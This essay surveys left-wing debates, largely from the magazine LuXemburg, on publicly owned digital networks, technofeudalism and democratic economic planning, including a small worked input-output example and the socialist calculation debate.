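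In 2016 Barcelona's left-wing city government made Bria its chief technology officer, giving her a chance to try another approach. A city is a sensible place to begin because it already runs buses, water supplies and housing, and buys technology for them. It can require in its contracts that the data belong to the public, and choose software that another supplier could later maintain. But it cannot build its own phones or a rival to Amazon's data centres, and a new council majority can cancel the policy. Morozov concluded that even a single country would be too small.

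### Surveillance, cost and foreign suppliers

The strongest objection to public networks is that the state could watch everyone who uses them. Fischbach gives the example of smart electricity meters. Old meters recorded only how much electricity a household used in a year, while smart meters supply current readings. Whether the electricity company is private or public, anyone who combines these readings with data from the heating and a smartphone can work out when people sleep, go out and come home.

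Riexinger proposes no barrier between public networks and the police or secret services. Wawzyniak does better, since she keeps the principle that organisations should collect as little data as possible, and data that was never stored cannot be handed over. Fischbach opposes secret access for the authorities on technical grounds. He argues that a back door cannot be kept for one user, because others will find it. A public network would therefore need limits on data collection and strong encryption from the start, and democratic supervision could not replace them.

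Morozov himself raises cost as an objection to simple versions of his plan. He says in LuXemburg that even Russia or China could not rebuild a substantial part of Silicon Valley's infrastructure alone, so several countries would have to act together. For Germany this suggests working through the European Union, but he thinks the EU has pushed privatisation and the free movement of data so far that the left must be critical of it or even hostile to it. He looked instead to the left-wing governments of Latin America, but within a year the left had lost power in both Argentina and Brazil. Wawzyniak, by contrast, is glad that the nation state is losing importance and expects Europe to regulate data protection and online trade.

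In 2015 Morozov warned that entrepreneurs in Germany and France wanted to profit from distrust of American firms. A European cloud company could reduce dependence on the United States while leaving people just as dependent on a private business. Morozov (2020) was more accommodating, arguing in the monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* that the left should not lightly dismiss a European fund to invest in technology companies, because otherwise investors from China, the Gulf states, Japan and the United States might buy them all. Such a fund would keep companies in Europe, but it would make them public only if it came with public shares and votes.

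Butollo (2025), in *Der Technologiewettlauf um Künstliche Intelligenz und seine Pathologien*, an article for a German trade union research journal, describes two AI races, one between companies for the most powerful language models and one between states. He finds that public-interest aims increasingly lose out to this competition. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to support its national companies, whoever owns them.

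### Are technology billionaires the new feudal lords?

The first issue of LuXemburg in 2025 came out after Donald Trump returned to the White House. In it, Lia Becker, an editor of the magazine, writes about an alliance between right-wing nationalists and authoritarian neoliberals, who want to destroy parts of the state in the name of innovation. Becker expects this mainly to give elites new ways to enrich themselves. The issue also includes Margit Mayer's essay on how Trump is rebuilding the state and, online, Cédric Durand's "The Coming Technofeudalism".

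*Technofeudalism* is the idea that the largest technology companies now make their money less by selling goods in competition with others than by charging for access, much as a feudal lord lived off his land. *Technofeudalism Is Just Capitalism* (2025), an article in the American socialist journal *Catalyst*, summarises Durand and the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis as arguing that Amazon, Facebook and Google own most of the digital space people need to work, communicate and organise, and can therefore extract enormous rents from them. For example, a shop that can hardly reach customers without Amazon has to accept Amazon's fees. The article objects that this is still capitalism.

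Morozov also rejects the idea of techno-feudalism. He published a scathing article in *Le Monde diplomatique* in August 2025, and Durand replied to it in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025). Durand also answered the philosopher Frédéric Lordon, who fears that people who attack a "techno-feudal" form of capitalism will lose sight of capitalism itself. Morozov's position is consistent with his interview ten years earlier, when he advised the left not to call digital capitalism exceptional and to keep asking about monopolies, imperialism and the arms industry.

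Durand and Morozov are closer on remedies. In an interview with Velásquez (2025), Durand proposed turning the big technology companies into public monopolies, which is similar to Morozov's demand for public operating systems and platforms. A monopoly can be useful because a single network that everyone can join is often better than five that don't connect. Durand would keep that advantage but replace private ownership with public ownership.

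But most of these companies are American, and their owners have moved closer to the US government. *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism*, a 2026 article from outside the magazine, starts with the guests at Trump's inauguration in January 2025, who included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and the heads of Google and Apple. It warns of a fusion of big business and state power and calls for a digital democracy to counter it. If the US government took over Google now, Trump's administration would control it, and users in Germany would have no vote on how it was run.

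## Can an economy be planned democratically, and would computers help?

If the public owned the networks, power stations and steelworks, someone would still have to decide what they should produce. Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone can do this without markets. LuXemburg returned to the argument in its 2024 issue, mainly because of climate change, and most of the contributors say little about computers.

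### The socialist calculation debate

The *socialist calculation debate* began in the 1920s, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that nobody could run an economy rationally without market prices. Suppose a town can build a bridge from either steel or concrete. A private builder compares the prices. Mises held that these prices exist only because the owners of steelworks and quarries trade with one another. Under common ownership, he thought, this trade would stop, and nobody could tell which bridge was more wasteful.

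The Polish socialist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself. It would raise the prices of scarce goods and lower the prices of surplus goods, and factories would adjust. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), a simulation study, points out that this procedure was already an algorithm, with observations, a rule for changing prices and a reaction from producers.

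Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, moved the argument from calculation to knowledge. He argued that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, depends on local circumstances and is often hard to put into words. A foreman may know that a machine jams in damp weather but never have written it down, and a faster computer can't use information that nobody has entered.

Computers have weakened only part of the case against planning. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) sorts the objections into moral, computational and epistemic (about knowledge). It says that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an obstacle, but that the epistemic objection remains unresolved because a planner might not know what to compute.

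### What a computer can and cannot work out

A small invented economy, which comes from none of the authors discussed here, makes the difference clearer. It produces only electricity and steel. Each unit of electricity uses up 0.2 units of electricity and 0.4 of steel, and each unit of steel uses up 0.3 units of electricity and 0.1 of steel. Users outside the two industries are to receive 60 units of electricity and 30 of steel. If E is the total output of electricity and S that of steel, then:

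E = 0.2E + 0.3S + 60

S = 0.4E + 0.1S + 30

The solution is E = 105 and S = 80. Of the 105 units of electricity, the power stations use 21 themselves and the steelworks use 24, which leaves 60. Of the 80 units of steel, 42 go to the power stations and 8 to the steelworks, which leaves 30. A real economy has millions of products, but the principle is the same, and computers routinely solve large systems of such equations.

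Someone has to choose 60 and 30 before the calculation can start. If people decide to make do with 50 units of electricity instead of 60, the required output changes to 90 units of electricity and about 73 of steel. Both plans are arithmetically correct, and the equations give no reason to prefer either. Hayek's objection applies to the planners' need to know the 0.2, the 0.4 and the other input figures.

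*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) states Mises's argument mathematically. It proves that no algorithm on a physical device can determine, for every economy and policy goal in the paper's formal language, whether some allocation of resources would achieve the goal. A computer can still solve particular cases, such as the one above, so Hayek's objection remains more serious in practice.

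### Does Amazon show that planning works?

Raul Zelik's comparison with Amazon in LuXemburg's round table resembles the argument of *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). That book, by Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, describes how large corporations use technology to coordinate their supply chains. Zelik wants such planning to serve most of the world's population instead of profit.

Amazon is good evidence that a huge organisation can process a huge amount of information, but much weaker evidence against Mises, because it buys goods, labour and electricity at market prices and learns from its sales whether it guessed right. It can also drop a product that loses money, an option a society does not have with its hospitals. Exploring Economics' *on democratic economic planning and macroeconomic transformation* likewise stresses that firms plan to extract a surplus. In the 2024 issue,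 Samuel Decker observes that state planning under capitalism also builds on markets. A government may subsidise a chip factory, but a private company still makes the investment and sells the chips.

Sabine Nuss, who prefers to speak of cooperation, adds that every society has to plan its production somehow, so the word "planning" does not distinguish a better society. Among the grassroots initiatives that give her hope, she names free-software projects, the only mention of software in the round table. Ulrike Herrmann brings up computers only to say, with some exaggeration, that millions of people who now sit comfortably at them would have to work on the land.

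Herrmann regards the rationing she proposes as a form of socialisation. Susanne Klatten, an heir to BMW, would keep her factory, but it might only be able to make wind turbines. She would keep her villa too, but have no water for the pool. Herrmann thinks the rich would accept this because the climate crisis threatens them as well, just as the British aristocracy feared an invasion by Hitler.

Judith Dellheim and Helge Peukert examine the British war economy in the same issue and find it a poor model. The government guaranteed the owners' profits and property if Britain won, and appointed industrialists to run much of the planning. It also had free supplies from the United States and Canada and about fifteen years of preparation. The owners gave up some power for a few years to keep it afterwards. A planned reduction in output would require them to give it up for good, so Zelik's doubts that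 they would consent seem justified.

Dominique Plihon describes a more peaceful example in France, where about twenty commissions of officials, employers, unions, consumer groups and academics negotiated national plans after 1946. This shows that planning can coexist with elections and private firms, but the French plans aimed for rapid growth. The state also controlled the largest banks, which it no longer does.

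### Seven models of democratic planning

Christoph Sorg, a social scientist at Humboldt University in Berlin, compares seven models in LuXemburg. In all of them, firms that depend on one another would no longer make their decisions separately and for profit. The models differ in how much they centralise, and Sorg describes a definite role for software in only two.

| Model | How the plan comes about | Role of software in Sorg's account |
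|---|---|---|
| Participatory economics | Councils of producers and consumers make proposals, and a technical board adjusts prices until the two sides match | None mentioned |
| Cyber-socialism | A central office drafts several plans, people vote, and the chosen plan binds every firm | Networked workplaces supply the data, and an optimisation method calculates the plans |
| Negotiated coordination | Affected groups distribute investment, while firms set their own prices and sell on markets | None mentioned |
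| Multi-level coordination | A democratic centre sets prices, local units plan production, and both keep adjusting | None mentioned |
| Digital socialism | Consumers list what they want, and firms receive points with which to obtain labour and materials | Online wish lists, in a kind of socialist Amazon |
| Commonism | Self-organised firms coordinate without a central plan or wages | None specified, though Sorg compares its signals to Wikipedia's red links for missing articles |
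| Labour-time accounting | Councils plan in hours of work, and a public accounting office approves their plans | None mentioned |

The magazine uses the phrase "digital socialism" as the name of a model that the economist Daniel Saros published in 2014. People would pay less for goods they had put on their wish list, which should encourage them to plan ahead. Sorg reports that many now doubt whether such lists are practical. Saros has abandoned the idea and moved to the libertarian right. The phrase also appears in the issue's references, in the title of a 2019 article by Evgeny Morozov.

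Sorg says that supercomputers could make a kind of digital central planning possible, but that more authors favour self-management using digital networks. His main argument for algorithms is that they save time. People would negotiate fundamental matters in person and leave prices, formulas or algorithms to coordinate the rest. Sorg does not say who would decide which matters are fundamental. This omission is serious because a routine rule for allotting steel could determine which town gets its bridge.

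Rabea Berfelde, Justus Henze, Samia Mohammed and Eva Völpel mention artificial intelligence in their essay for the issue as one subject of the new debate. They also quote Simon Schaupp and Georg Jochum, who wrote in a 2019 essay for the magazine that digital means of control could make it technically possible to discuss complex economic questions in a radically democratic way. The four are less interested in feasibility than in who would do the planning and who would own the factories.

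### Why would anyone carry out the plan?

Simon Sutterlütti, an economist and historian, opens his essay in LuXemburg by citing Gerhard Schürer, who ran East Germany's planning commission for 25 years. Schürer concluded in 1999 that total planning was unmanageable even with the best computer technology.

Sutterlütti is mainly concerned with incentives. East German factories misled the planners about their capacity so that they would get easy targets and earn the bonus for meeting them. Suppose the steelworks in the invented economy reports that each unit of steel takes 0.4 units of electricity, when it really takes 0.3. The planners would then order about 118 units of electricity and 86 of steel, instead of 105 and 80, and the steelworks would have power to spare. A faster computer would not prevent this, because it would calculate the plan from the same false figure.

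Workers had similar reasons not to work hard. Erich Hanke, a professor of Marxism-Leninism, complained that builders went shopping during working hours, and he recommended the proven methods of capitalist employers. Sutterlütti sees a dilemma, because less competition protects workers from exhaustion but also allows them to do less as long as they work mainly for a wage.

He discusses two possible solutions. In the economist Pat Devine's negotiated coordination, firms compete for customers, but committees decide which of them may grow. The committees consider ecology, local conditions and whether the staff are content, as well as the accounts. Other socialists want to abolish wages, so that people choose their work because they think it useful. Sutterlütti, who helped develop commonism, a model of this second kind, concedes that volunteers might share the work unfairly. Devine's model at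 least has a check on firms that does not depend on everyone's good intentions.

### One number or many?

A market judges every decision by profit alone. Most of the new models also use a single unit, such as hours of work. Sutterlütti objects that the quickest method may be dangerous, hierarchical or bad for the environment. Paul Cockshott and his colleagues, who favour computerised central planning, therefore now include carbon dioxide emissions in the price of goods.

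The Viennese socialist Otto Neurath argued for planning directly in physical quantities, such as tonnes of wheat or hectares of land. Troy Vettese and Drew Pendergrass follow him in *Half-Earth Socialism* (2022), for which they drafted a planning algorithm. One of their plans allows 2,000 watts of energy per person and 2 degrees of warming, and aims to leave half the planet to nature. It would require everyone to go vegan and would still need biofuel crops on more than 35 per cent of the Earth's surface, which conflicts with that aim. Another plan restricts private cars and unnecessary industry, halves the demand for fuel and needs biofuel crops on 20 per cent of the surface. A world parliament would choose between the plans.

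The issue's clearest description of a useful job for software is an algorithm that works out how much of the other goals must be given up to meet each one, while people make the choice. Critics fear that people would spend their lives in meetings. Sutterlütti suggests using a single unit for everyday decisions and physical quantities for medium-term goals, but says only practice can show whether this works.

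### Conflicting interests, care and the choice of a job

Drawing on East German experience, Lutz Brangsch argues in his LuXemburg essay that conflicts of interest survived the end of private ownership, although early communists had expected the two to disappear together. When governments gave firms more independence, the firms became more innovative but incomes grew less equal. When governments withdrew that independence, performance fell and goods ran short. East Germany's central planning, Yugoslavia's self-managed firms and Hungary's more independent ones all failed to solve the problem.

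Brangsch concludes from an experiment in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre that an analysis of people's interests has to come before digital planning. Residents compared needs with resources and set priorities for the public budget. The organisers worked out how to use software and the internet only afterwards. The experiment eventually failed because right-wing conservatives and left-wing vanguardists opposed it.

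Heide Lutosch, an author and translator, says that models of planning leave out children. She calculates that caring for a newborn takes 20 hours of work a day. The baby needs physical contact for twelve hours, and for another four it sleeps soundly enough for a parent to do light chores. A parent must be on call for the other eight, which she counts as four hours of work. Shared among four parents, this comes to 35 hours a week each. Zelik had raised the prospect of a twenty-hour week of paid work, but Lutosch expects total working time to rise once planners count care.

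She also doubts that planners can find out people's needs just by asking, and says that care is not a fixed list of tasks to digitise or automate. Barbara Fried and Alex Wischnewski describe a local approach in Barcelona, where the left-wing city government assigned teams of about twelve carers to some fifty clients in the same neighbourhood and recorded which needs existing services did not meet.

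Alex Demirović asks who decides what work a person does, and objects that debates on planning neglect individuals' freedom to choose their work and which abilities to develop. Planning models usually assume that enough people with the right skills exist and will fill the available posts. But a plan may call for 500 nurses in a town where only 300 people want to nurse. An algorithm can detect the shortfall, but whether to persuade, pay or compel people to fill it is a political decision.

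In the subtitle of "Conflicts without End?", Jenny Stupka asks what people must learn to plan democratically. Kalle Kunkel, who has worked as a union organiser in hospitals, gives a practical answer by comparing health planning to participatory town planning, where experts make sure that a building will not collapse and present the remaining questions so that others can discuss them. Patients, staff and those who pay for health insurance would still want different things.

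### What can planners learn from the power grid?

The electricity grid, the subject of an essay by Uwe Witt, is LuXemburg's best test of large-scale planning, because generators must every second produce exactly as much power as people use. Germany's four grid operators compare forecasts of supply and demand for each quarter-hour, then correct imbalances within seconds. The average customer loses power for only twelve minutes a year. Balancing the grid this way requires software, which Witt does not discuss.

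The state also plans the expansion of renewable energy and invites companies to bid for new wind and solar plants. But Witt thinks price signals are indispensable for coordinating hundreds of thousands of producers as the weather changes. He is critical of the market, which gave many power companies enormous extra profits during the 2022 gas crisis. His example therefore supports extensive public planning but also lends some weight to Hayek.

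Jakob Heyer would go further and plan the switch to clean energy centrally, with binding targets for output and emissions. He wants much of the remaining economy to be controlled through constant feedback ("cybernetic" control), but does not describe the software. His main historical evidence is Soviet industrialisation, which he condemns as brutal. That example shows that central planning can build heavy industry fast, but it is much weaker evidence on whether production can be reduced by consent.

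Planners also need data that companies may not want to share, and a better algorithm would not provide it. Katalin Gennburg, a member of Berlin's parliament for Die Linke, asked which businesses used the most water. The city's environment department refused to tell her, citing data protection, although large businesses took a quarter of the public supply in 2019.

### Research since 2024

Outside the magazine, Beckmann, Maschke and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic Planned Economy in the Age of Digitalisation and the Climate Crisis*, an editorial for the journal *PROKLA*, ask whether planning should correct capitalism or replace it, and whether it would lead to an association of free people or merely to a technically optimised society. Sorg and Sutterlütti co-wrote the editorial, so this debate partly overlaps with the magazine's. Berfelde and Blumenfeld (2024), in *Von der Vergesellschaftung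 zur Planung und wieder zurück*, find that earlier advocates of socialisation already wanted both planning and a democratic economy. Sorg also co-edited a two-volume collection that continues the discussion, which Literaturforum im Brecht-Haus presented in Berlin in *Demokratische Planwirtschaft als Alternative zum Kapitalismus?* (2026).

Computer scientists have made more technical proposals. *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science* (2025) suggests using AI to analyse the flow of materials through the European economy. One of its methods is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The data would come from a record of every product sold in the EU. It could supply many of the input figures that planners lack, if companies report them honestly.

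Simulations could compare different ways of planning before anyone tries them on real people. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares planning by a single centre with planning by several, but acknowledges that the systems in its experiment do not yet face the same problem of discovery. Hayek's question of how planners would learn what nobody has yet told them is therefore still open.
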